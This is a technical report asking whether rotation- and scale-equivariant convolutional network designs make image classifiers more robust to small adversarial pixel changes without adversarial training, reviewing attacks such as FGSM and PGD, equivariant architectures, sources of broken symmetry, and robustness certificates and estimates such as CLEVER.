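# Can symmetry built into a network's architecture improve adversarial robustness without adversarial training?

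## Small perturbations, the usual defence and the question about architecture

Adversarial robustness is an image classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way have very little of this ability. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, can turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered in this way. It improves robustness considerably, but it requires more computation and reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Another approach keeps the ordinary training and changes the architecture, so that the network's weights reflect the fact that a frog turned on its side is still a frog. The question is whether this also makes the network harder to fool.

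### Scores, gradients and adversarial examples

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The next layer applies its own filters to that record. The final layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. During training, a loss function uses the scores to calculate a single measure of error, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce it.

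The calculation that gives a direction for changing the weights can also give one for changing the pixels. An attacker who has the network can hold the weights fixed and differentiate a class score with respect to each of the 3,072 inputs in a single backward pass. The result is the score's gradient, a list of how fast the score rises as each input increases. The attacker can then see which inputs to raise and which to lower to shrink the margin, the lead of the correct class over its rival.

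Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate images.

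"Shortest" needs a measure of length, and two are common. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the perturbation under the chosen norm. A classifier is robust at an image, for a given norm and ε, if no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class.

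Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of eight levels is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0 to 1 scale. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8. The RobustBench leaderboard, whose entries *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses, uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Scores under different norms are not comparable. Shifting all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

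### Why tiny changes add up, and how attacks find them

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest explanation. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m, then raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε increases the score by ε × m × n. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.03, each input contributes only 0.0003, but the total is about 0.92. If the score is the correct class's margin, reversing these changes lowers it by the same amount, which eliminates any margin smaller than 0.92. If the direction of each change is random instead, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017, some 55 times less.

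Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network, though not a single weighted sum, behaves enough like one near a given image for the arithmetic to carry over. The approximation is loose, because many networks are made up of many linear pieces. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that an image and its attacked version lie on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The weighted-sum example explains how small changes can accumulate, but it does not predict how far a real network's score will move.

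From the linear picture Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label, and the sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1. Every pixel value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this single step at ε = 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

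Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which clips any value that a step has moved more than ε from the original image back to that limit. A careful attacker also runs the attack from several random starting points within the budget and keeps the result that is worst for the network.

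PGD is a stronger test than FGSM because the loss surface is curved. FGSM takes one full-sized step in a direction computed at the starting image, and that direction may be a poor one by the end of the step. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the direction at each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to withstand attack. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM at 8/255, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. This is decent evidence that more restarts of PGD would gain little, although there could still be a point with higher loss that gradients fail to reach.

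The gap can be far wider than ten points. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a network on plain FGSM examples that reached 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. The network had become resistant only to the kind of perturbation used in training, and not to similar ones. A good FGSM score alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

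Even accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy. The attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, and some networks have gradients that mislead it (gradient masking). Researchers now usually also test with AutoAttack, a stronger, standardised set of four attacks. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), one network kept 55.77% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 49.44% under AutoAttack.

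### Adversarial training and its price

Mądry and colleagues wrote the standard defence as one problem nested inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Each batch needs new adversarial examples because every update changes which alterations raise the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used FGSM for a version that needs less computation. They gave equal weight to clean and altered images, and cut their digit network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%.

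One drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. Each attack step needs its own gradient, so training with N steps of PGD takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training, by Wong and colleagues' estimate. Faster methods have weakened this objection. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reused gradients between the attack and the weight update and reported speed-ups of 7 to 30 times over other strong methods. Wong and colleagues then found that FGSM training works after all if each attack starts from a random point, and that an epoch of it (one pass through the training images) takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs. When Pan and Yao trained the same mid-sized network, a ResNet-18, with every method, PGD training with weight averaging took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a refined one-step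 method took 2,647 seconds and reached 49.89%. An architectural defence that saves only training time therefore now has to compete with methods much faster than the 2017 procedure.

The loss of clean accuracy has been harder to reduce. Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's robust networks with ordinary networks of matching architecture and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 3.50 points at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Roughly half of the matches across the whole leaderboard are to a related architecture, because no figure was published for the exact one. When only exact matches are counted, the losses are slightly larger, at 7.92 and 4.04 points.

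Some of that loss may be unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task with one feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others that each correlate with it very weakly. Pooling the weak features gives almost perfect accuracy, but an attacker can reverse the pooled prediction by shifting each of them slightly. As a result, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy. A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way relies on the weak features, and its robust accuracy is below 1%.

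This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to get robustness from architecture alone. If natural images resemble the artificial task, a network trained on clean pictures will use faint features whenever they help, unless its structure rules them out. Rotation symmetry rules out features that depend on the image's orientation, but it is not obvious that these are the fragile ones.

### Three kinds of robustness

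Research on symmetry and robustness often uses "robustness" for three different properties, even though a network can have one without the others. These are resistance to rotated or resized images, to random corruption, and to worst-case pixel changes.

Spatial robustness means keeping the right answer when the image is turned, shifted or resized. Symmetry in the weights promotes this property most directly, so finding it in such a network is not very surprising. It is very different from resistance to small pixel changes. A quarter turn of a photograph typically changes many pixel values by much more than the usual budget of 0.031, and almost none of the changes within that budget correspond to a rotation. Tsipras and colleagues list rotations and translations separately from the norm-bounded perturbations they study. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*,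 also treats small perturbations and natural variation in different parts, with different training methods for each.

Random corruption includes noise, blur, fog, compression and similar damage that isn't designed to fool the classifier. The usual test set, CIFAR-10C, contains 19 types at five levels of severity. The coin-toss arithmetic above suggests why random noise is so much easier to withstand than an attack. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images barely readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Training on random noise doesn't help much against attacks either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as their attack, and those networks still misclassified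 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% without such training.

This report is about the remaining property, resistance to the worst change within the budget. Results on rotated or noisy images are only indirect evidence of it.

### What a positive answer needs

In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's design can improve adversarial robustness without adversarial training. They used equivariant layers, whose features rotate or rescale when the image does, and they report gains. They acknowledge that they used small datasets and did not measure the extra computation these layers require.

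To show convincingly that built-in symmetry improves robustness, an experiment would have to compare an equivariant network with an ordinary one of equal size and clean accuracy, both trained only on clean images. The equivariant network would have to make fewer errors under the strongest attack available. The networks should be the same size because Mądry and colleagues found that widening a network trained only on clean images makes it more resistant to one-step attacks. If the equivariant network were larger, its size could explain its advantage.

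Networks compared for robustness need matching clean accuracy, because a classifier can be robust simply by ignoring its input. A network that labels every image "frog" is immune to every attack and respects every symmetry, but scores 10% on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse into roughly this state under adversarial training. Milder cases are harder to spot, since a less accurate network's accuracy can drop less under attack just because it had fewer correct answers to begin with.

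The rest of the training recipe needs to be the same too, including routine steps such as random crops and mirror flips. These details can change a robustness score by more than the effect under study. In Pan and Yao's tests, adding weight averaging (keeping a running average of the weights during training) to PGD training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% with the same architecture and data.

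Many-step PGD with random restarts is a reasonable minimum attack, followed by AutoAttack and, if the network's design might interfere with its gradients, an adaptive attack written for that design. To show that symmetry improves robustness, the equivariant network has to outperform a comparable non-equivariant network at a stated perturbation budget by more than the variation between training runs. It does not have to match an adversarially trained network.

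## How rotation and scale symmetry are built into the weights

An ordinary convolutional network already has translation symmetry built into its weights. It applies each filter with the same weights at every position, so when a shape moves across the image, the filter's responses move with it. A rotation- or scale-equivariant network also applies each filter at several orientations or sizes, using the same set of weights for every copy. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) introduced the best-known version, the G-CNN.

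### Groups, orbits and equivariance

A group is a set of transformations in which doing any two in succession gives another member of the set, and each has an inverse in the set that undoes it. Quarter turns form a small group. A 90° turn followed by a 180° turn is a 270° turn, and one more 90° turn returns the image to its original position. The orbit of an image is the set of all versions that the group produces from it, so a photograph of a frog has an orbit of four images under quarter turns. The group p4 combines quarter turns with shifts by whole pixels.

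A function f, which may be one layer or a whole network, is equivariant to a group if

f(g·x) = ρ(g) f(x)

for every image x and every transformation g in the group. Here g·x is the transformed image, and ρ(g) is a known change to the features, which need not be the same as the change to the image. If ρ(g) leaves the features as they are, then f(g·x) = f(x) and f is invariant.

A classifier needs invariance only at its output, where the label should stay the same when the image is rotated or rescaled. Its earlier layers do better with equivariance, because discarding orientation loses information about whether an object's parts are in the right relation to each other. A stack of equivariant layers is also equivariant, because each layer passes a known change on to the next.

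### Why ordinary convolution follows shifts but not turns

To compute its response at position p, a filter ψ multiplies each nearby pixel by a weight and adds up the products:

response(p) = Σ_q x(q) ψ(q − p)

The weight for pixel q depends only on q − p, its displacement from p. Shifting the image by five pixels therefore moves every response by five pixels without changing its value, except near the borders.

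Rotating an image changes the displacements between its pixels. Cohen and Welling showed that filtering a rotated image is the same as filtering the original with the filter rotated the opposite way, then rotating the output. The filtering is therefore equivariant to quarter turns only if the filter looks the same after a quarter turn, and most useful filters do not.

Take a 3×3 filter whose columns hold −1, 0 and 1. It detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right. On a patch with columns 0, 0 and 1 its response is 3, because three weights of 1 meet three bright pixels. Now turn the patch a quarter turn anticlockwise, so that the bright pixels fill the top row. The response becomes −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. A layer with only this filter detects the edge in one image and misses it in the other. If the layer also has the three turned copies of the filter, the responses are:

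| Patch | Original filter | Filter turned 90° | Filter turned 180° | Filter turned 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright column on the right | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Bright row at the top | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The quarter turn has moved the four responses one place along, with the last going to the front, and their maximum is still 3.

### A p4 network, layer by layer

The first layer of a p4 network does what the table shows at every position in the image. It stores one filter, makes three rotated copies and produces four feature maps, one per orientation. Rotating the image by 90° rotates each map by 90° and shifts the order of the four maps cyclically. This relationship is exact because rotating a filter by 90° only rearranges its weights on the square grid, so the copies need no interpolation. During training, the errors from all four copies update the one stored filter.

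The second layer receives four orientation channels for each feature, so its filters need a separate grid of weights for each channel. In the notation of *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021), the orientation dimension has size 1 at the input and 4 in every layer after that. To turn such a filter, the layer turns each of the four grids and also moves them one place along the cycle. Suppose a filter detects a corner by combining an edge that is bright on the right with one that is bright at the top. Its turned copy has to combine an edge that is bright at the top with one that is bright on the left, and the cycling of the grids does this. Cohen and Welling write the operation as

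response(g) = Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h)

where g and h each stand for a position together with an orientation. It is the ordinary formula with g⁻¹h, the relative position and orientation, in place of the displacement q − p.

The usual step between layers sets negative responses to zero. It acts on each number separately, so it preserves the pattern. Any constant that the layer adds must be the same for all four orientations of a feature.

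At the end, the network takes the maximum over the four orientations, as the "group pooling" layer does in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018), and then pools over all positions. The resulting scores are invariant to quarter turns. Pooling over orientations earlier is less accurate. On randomly rotated MNIST digits, Cohen and Welling measured an error of 5.03% for an ordinary network, 3.21% for one that pooled over orientations in every layer and 2.28% for one that pooled over them only at the end.

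This invariance does not extend to small pixel changes. Six of the example filter's weights are 1 or −1, so an attacker who may change every pixel by ε can lower the filter's response from 3 to 3 − 6ε, with or without the turned copies. The p4 design makes the copies share the same weights, but training still determines how large those weights are.

### Other angles

Four orientations leave out most rotations. Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016), in *Harmonic Networks*, covered all angles by restricting the shape of the filters. Each filter has the form

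W(r, φ) = R(r) · e^{i(mφ + β)}

where r is the distance from the filter's centre and φ the angle around it. Training adjusts the radial profile R and the offset β, while the designer chooses the whole number m, the rotation order. The responses are complex numbers, which have a size and a phase. Turning the patch by any angle θ multiplies the response by e^{imθ}, which changes its phase and leaves its size alone. With m = 1, for instance, a quarter turn changes a response of 3 into 3i. The orders of successive filters add up, so the network keeps features of different orders in separate streams, and a final order of zero gives an invariant output.

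This is exact for continuous images but not for pixels. Worrall and colleagues blur and resample to reduce the error, and they avoid max-pooling. When they rotated an input to one layer, the size of the response stayed nearly constant, with small periodic fluctuations. *Beyond classification* (2026) reports that the performance of Harmonic Networks depends heavily on the chosen orders and the number of rings in each filter, but still treats the networks as a good benchmark.

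*Oriented Response Networks* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2017) stays closer to the p4 method. Its networks store each filter once and rotate it to N orientations, usually four or eight. Most rotations don't map a square grid onto itself, so the networks generally estimate the rotated weights by interpolation. For a 3×3 filter with eight orientations, they instead move the eight outer weights one place around the centre for each 45° of rotation. At the end, the network either keeps the maximum response over orientations or reorders the responses so that the strongest comes first.

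### Resized images

*Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders, 2019) shows that filtering a resized image gives the same result as filtering the original with an inversely resized filter and then resizing the output. An ordinary layer doesn't have these resized filters, so it is not scale-equivariant.

Wang and colleagues supply the missing sizes by resizing the image. Their scale branch makes copies at several sizes, applies the same filters to each, brings the resulting maps back to a common resolution and then concatenates or averages them. Sosnovik and colleagues resize the filters instead. They write each filter as a weighted sum of smooth patterns, which they calculate in advance at every size. Training adjusts only the weights in the sum, which all sizes share.

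Neither method can be exact. Resizing has to estimate values between pixels, and shrinking an image permanently discards fine detail. Enlarging also pushes the edges of the picture out of the frame, while shrinking leaves a border to fill. Repeated enlargement never returns an image to its start, as four quarter turns do, so any finite list of sizes runs out. With filters at sizes 1, 1.5 and 2.25, enlarging the image by 1.5 moves each response to the next size up, and the last response would need a filter at 3.375, which the network doesn't have. A finite list of sizes is a group only if it contains just the size 1, although Wang and colleagues call theirs a group.

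The equivariance error can still be small. Sosnovik and colleagues compared resizing before and after their layers, using random weights, and found a relative squared difference of not much more than 6% in networks 50 layers deep. The difference grew when they shrank the image by more than a factor of 16 or let layers combine neighbouring sizes. On STL-10, a set of 96-pixel photographs in ten classes, their best network had a classification error of 8.51%, compared with 11.48% for an ordinary one. The version that combined neighbouring sizes had an error of 14.08%, which they attribute to its larger equivariance error.

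*Polar Transformer Networks* (Esteves, Allen-Blanchette and colleagues, 2017) instead redraws the image in new coordinates around a predicted centre, so that rotation becomes a vertical shift and resizing a horizontal one. An ordinary convolution can then handle both, because its output shifts with its input. The networks still benefited from training on rotated copies, because interpolation and the finite number of angles make the redrawn images differ slightly from exact shifts.

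### What breaks the symmetry in practice

A p4 layer is exact on paper, but the networks that researchers train often aren't. One cause is stride, the number of pixels a filter moves between positions. Networks commonly use a stride of 2 to shrink their feature maps. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, proved that a layer stays exactly equivariant to quarter turns only if

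(i − k) mod s = 0

for an input i pixels wide, a filter k pixels wide and a stride of s. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so a 3×3 filter with a stride of 2 fails the test, since 29 is odd. The filter's fifteen positions cover columns 1 to 31 and never reach the last one. After a quarter turn, the neglected strip is a different edge of the picture. An input 33 pixels wide has no such strip. *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) had already reported the problem in its own CIFAR-10 networks.

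Training can exploit a single missed column. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a tiny p4 network, with pooling over orientations, to distinguish an image from the same image rotated by a quarter turn. It succeeded perfectly when the image was 32 pixels wide but could not tell the two apart at 33. They then trained a larger p4 network to classify ImageNet photographs, without explicitly training it to detect orientation. During training, the equivariance error in its last stage rose above its value under random weights. An error measured before training, like the 6% for scale, may therefore understate the error afterwards.

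They also compared three versions of a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10, adjusting the input size so that one p4 version met the condition and the other did not:

| Network | Accuracy on upright images | Average accuracy over the four quarter turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.20% | 52.68% |
| p4, approximate | 94.80% | 79.19% |
| p4, exact | 93.41% | 93.41% |

Rotating the images lowered the approximate network's score by more than 15 points but did not lower the exact network's. Any experiment on "equivariant" networks that didn't check the input size may have tested networks that were only approximately equivariant.

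Stride also damages the shift symmetry that ordinary networks are supposed to have. With a stride of 2, a one-pixel shift makes the layer sample different positions, so only shifts by an even number of pixels produce a matching shift in the output. In *Group Equivariant Subsampling*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2021) designed replacement layers that preserve both shift and rotation symmetry.

The effect of padding, the border of zeros that many layers add around their input, is harder to assess. A border of equal width on all sides looks the same after a quarter turn, so it should not harm symmetry under quarter turns. It does affect symmetry under shifts, because a network can use the border to work out where in the frame an object lies. Edixhoven and colleagues found that padding strongly influenced how well p4 networks handled unseen rotations, but could not explain why.

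A fully connected last layer can undo the symmetry built into earlier layers. It has a separate weight for each position and orientation, so rotating the image pairs each response with a different weight. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on upright digits and tested them on randomly rotated ones. The ordinary network misclassified 56.28% of the rotated digits. An eight-orientation network misclassified 16.21% when it aligned its responses before the last layer, but 58.98% when it did not. Without that alignment, its equivariant filters gave no benefit on this test.

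An ordinary convolution breaks the network's rotation equivariance wherever it appears. If it comes first, its features for a rotated image are not rotated versions of its features for the original, so the p4 layers after it have no rotation relationship to preserve. If it comes later, it treats the four orientations as unrelated inputs. The parallel and cascaded designs of Wang and colleagues mix ordinary and equivariant layers, so they have equivariant parts but are not equivariant as a whole.

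### Computation and parameter counts

Cohen and Welling describe the overhead of their method as negligible, but this refers to the step of rotating the filters. The convolution itself takes about as much computation as an ordinary one with the full, expanded set of filters, and that amount depends on what the experimenter holds constant.

Most experimenters give the p4 network and the ordinary network the same number of stored weights. An ordinary layer of 3×3 filters with 64 input and 64 output channels stores 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. A p4 layer with 64 input channels and 64 filters would need four times as many, because each filter has a grid for every incoming orientation. Halving both the input channels and the filters brings the count back to 32 × 32 × 4 × 9 = 36,864. But those 32 filters, each in four orientations, produce 128 feature maps, and the layer performs four times as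 many multiplications as the ordinary one.

Cohen and Welling matched their CIFAR-10 networks by parameter count, as did Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, with 2.6 million parameters in each network. When parameter counts are equal, the p4 network is wider and uses more computation. Edixhoven and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may partly explain why p4 networks do better even on upright images. Robustness comparisons may be confounded in the same way, given Mądry and colleagues' finding about wider networks.

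Zhou and colleagues matched width instead, giving their eight-orientation networks one eighth as many filters per layer as the ordinary network. The version with alignment had 31% of the ordinary network's parameters and took 17.8 seconds per epoch, compared with 16.4 for the ordinary network. A fair test could include both kinds of match, because matching parameters gives the equivariant network more computation, while matching width gives it fewer parameters.

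Harmonic Networks need extra computation because they use complex numbers, and each complex multiplication takes four real ones. Worrall and colleagues estimate that 16 channels with two rotation orders require as much computation as 64 ordinary channels. For scale symmetry, training time depends more on the method than on the symmetry itself. In Sosnovik and colleagues' tests on 28-pixel digits, with about 495,000 parameters per network, their method and an ordinary network both took 3.8 seconds per epoch. Methods that rescaled images or filters during training took between 13.5 and 25.4 seconds.

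### Fixed by the weights or learned from the data

Data augmentation is a simpler way to handle rotation. It trains an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of its images, without imposing symmetry on the weights. Training rewards correct classification of the rotated copies, but does not constrain the network's intermediate layers or its behavior on other kinds of image.

Augmentation helps, though usually less than built-in symmetry does. On rotated digits, Worrall and colleagues found that augmentation cut an ordinary network's error from 5.03% to 3.50%, compared with 2.28% for the p4 network and 1.69% for a Harmonic Network without augmentation. The Harmonic Network had about 50% more parameters than the ordinary one, which may explain part of the difference between them.

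For robustness, the more important difference is in the scores behind the predictions. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that networks trained with augmentation classified rotated images accurately, but their scores changed considerably with rotation. The margin can therefore be large in one orientation and small in another, even when the predicted class is the same. An exactly invariant network has the same margin in every orientation. Ordinary weights can come close to this. In the same experiments, adding a penalty for changes under rotation reduced the variation in scores to the level of networks with shared weights.

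Learned invariance is also somewhat less dependable on unfamiliar images. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that networks equivariant to 45° rotations were more invariant than augmented networks on images unlike those used in training. The difference was negligible compared with the gap between augmented networks and networks with random weights.

Fixed symmetry also prevents the network from using orientation when it is informative. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a network that is exactly invariant to half turns must give both the same scores. On upright digits, Edixhoven and colleagues measured 97.69% accuracy for the exact p4 network and about 98.5% for the approximate ones. Photographs of animals and vehicles are mostly upright too, which may be why the approximate network was also more accurate on upright CIFAR-10 images.

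## What proofs say about symmetry and sensitivity

An invariant classifier is equally robust at every orientation of an image. The proof takes a few lines and needs no approximation for quarter turns, but it does not show whether that robustness is high or low. Wang and colleagues argue that symmetry also increases robustness by making the network's gradients better behaved, but their theorems do not establish this.

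### Equal robustness along an orbit

Take an invariant classifier f, an image x and a quarter turn g, and suppose that a perturbation δ changes the label of x. Turning x + δ gives the same result as turning x and δ separately and adding them, so

f(gx + gδ) = f(g(x + δ)) = f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) = f(gx)

The turned perturbation gδ therefore changes the label of the turned image gx. A quarter turn only moves pixel values to new positions, so gδ has the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms as δ. The same argument with the opposite turn rules out a shorter perturbation at gx. So the distance to the nearest adversarial example is the same at x and gx.

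The argument applies only if the network is exactly invariant and the transformation preserves the norm. Trained p4 networks often lack exact invariance because of stride. A 45° rotation blends neighbouring pixels and usually changes the norm a little. Doubling an image's width and height turns each changed value into about four, which roughly doubles the perturbation's ℓ2 norm.

The argument sets no minimum for the distance. For example, a classifier could add up all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, multiply the sum by 1,000, round down, and output "frog" if the result is even and "ship" if it is odd. Rotating the image by a quarter turn doesn't change the sum, so the classifier is exactly invariant to that rotation, but changing a single value by 0.001 always changes its output.

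Some ways of building in invariance can add sensitivity. Canonicalisation, for example, turns every input to a standard pose before an ordinary network processes it. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) tested a trained network of this kind on point clouds (sets of points in space). Near a symmetric cloud, where the standard pose is ambiguous, the outputs for neighbouring inputs differed by 4% on average, compared with 0.09% near a cloud without symmetry. A p4 network has no canonicalisation step, but the alignment in Zhou and colleagues' networks, which puts the strongest orientation first, could cause a similar jump when two orientations are almost equally strong.

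Equal robustness is still useful against an attacker who may rotate the image before perturbing it. Suppose an ordinary network's nearest adversarial examples lie at a distance of 0.010 for the upright image and 0.006, 0.004 and 0.008 for its three rotations. The attacker will choose the rotation with distance 0.004. Rotating first doesn't help against an invariant network, because the distance is the same in all four orientations. But the usual robustness test leaves the images upright, so it compares 0.010 with the invariant network's distance, which could be larger or smaller.

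### Guarantees for transformed inputs

The same reasoning extends any robustness guarantee that an invariant classifier already has. In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) proved that if such a classifier gives one label throughout a region of inputs, it also gives that label to every transformed version of those inputs. For a p4 network, a guarantee that covers all changes of up to ε to an upright photograph also covers all changes of up to ε to its three rotated copies. The total region covered may be four times as large, but ε is the same for each copy.

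Continuous symmetries help more. If a point-cloud classifier ignores the position of the whole cloud, an attacker who moves every point by the same amount uses none of the budget. Only the change that remains after subtracting this common shift counts.

Schuchardt and Günnemann also worked out how much more invariance could contribute. They started from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common label and derives a guaranteed radius from the size of the majority. They then calculated the best guarantee obtainable from that majority and the known invariance together. This guarantee can be much stronger than the one that only adds transformed copies, but they found the two to be close in practical settings.

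In a symmetric task, the usual definition of robustness is itself questionable. A large change in the input may leave its meaning untouched, and sometimes the correct output has to change. A system that predicts a path from drone footage, for instance, should turn its prediction when the drone turns, even if the camera is noisy. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, therefore measure the distance between two inputs after the best possible alignment:

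d̂(x, x′) = min over g of d(x, gx′)

They compare outputs after undoing the transformation. A prediction is robust under their definition if

d_out( f(x), g⁻¹ f(gx′) ) ≤ t

for every transformation g and every x′ within ε of x, where t is the largest acceptable change in the output. In classification, transformations leave the label alone and t is zero. The label then has to survive any change within the budget, followed by any transformation in the group.

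An equivariant model satisfies this definition exactly when it satisfies the ordinary one with the same ε. Its output f(gx′) equals g f(x′), so g⁻¹ cancels the transformation and leaves the ordinary comparison between f(x) and f(x′). An equivariant model therefore needs only a proof of ordinary robustness, though equivariance doesn't help with that proof. A non-equivariant model would need a further proof to cover the transformations. The symmetry must also suit the task. Schuchardt and colleagues consider a rotation-invariant distance reasonable for outlining cell nuclei but not for reading digits.

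Networks with the same symmetry can differ in how robust they are. In one experiment, they applied randomised smoothing to PointNet and DGCNN, two point-cloud classifiers that ignore the order of the points. Both were more than 80% accurate, but DGCNN had considerably higher provable robustness.

### Margins, gradients and the CLEVER score

To argue that symmetry makes a network more robust, and not just equally robust in every orientation, Wang and colleagues turn to its gradients. Their starting point is a bound from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Let M(x) be the margin over one rival class, and let L be the largest size that the gradient of M reaches anywhere in a region around x. L is known as the local Lipschitz constant. A perturbation δ that stays in the region can lower the margin by at most L × ‖δ‖, so the rival cannot overtake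 the correct class unless

‖δ‖ ≥ M(x) / L

The smallest such ratio over all rival classes is a guaranteed distance, up to the edge of the region.

The right measure of the gradient depends on which norm limits the perturbation. For ℓ2 perturbations, it is the gradient's ordinary length. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because the attacker can change every pixel at once. In the earlier example of 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the ℓ1 norm is 30.72, so a margin of 0.92 guarantees that no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than about 0.03 can change the prediction.

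L is hard to find because it depends on the steepest point in a region with thousands of dimensions. Calculating it exactly takes far more computation than sampling, according to the survey *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026). Weng and colleagues therefore estimate it with a method called CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. They choose 1,024 random points around the image, compute the gradient's size at each and keep the largest. They repeat this 500 times and fit the 500 maxima to a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes maxima that have an upper limit. They use the fitted limit as their estimate of L and divide the margin by it to get the CLEVER score.

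The bound is proven, but the score only estimates it. In Weng and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, an attack sometimes found an adversarial example at a smaller distance from the image than the score, which could not happen if the score were a true lower bound. With ℓ2 perturbations, this occurred for at most 4% of images on two of their networks, but for up to 25% on the third, Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues add that the difference was fairly small in most of these cases.

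Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a network on which the estimate fails completely. The construction rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels before passing it to a fragile network. The network works almost as before, but the rounding function is a staircase, flat everywhere except at its jumps. Random points nearly always land on a flat part, where the gradient is zero, so CLEVER gives the network an extremely high robustness score. The theory doesn't cover a true staircase, which has no finite L. It does cover a function with very steep ramps in place of the jumps, but samples can still miss the ramps. Numerical rounding inside a computer can accidentally have the same effect, and the score doesn't show when this has happened.

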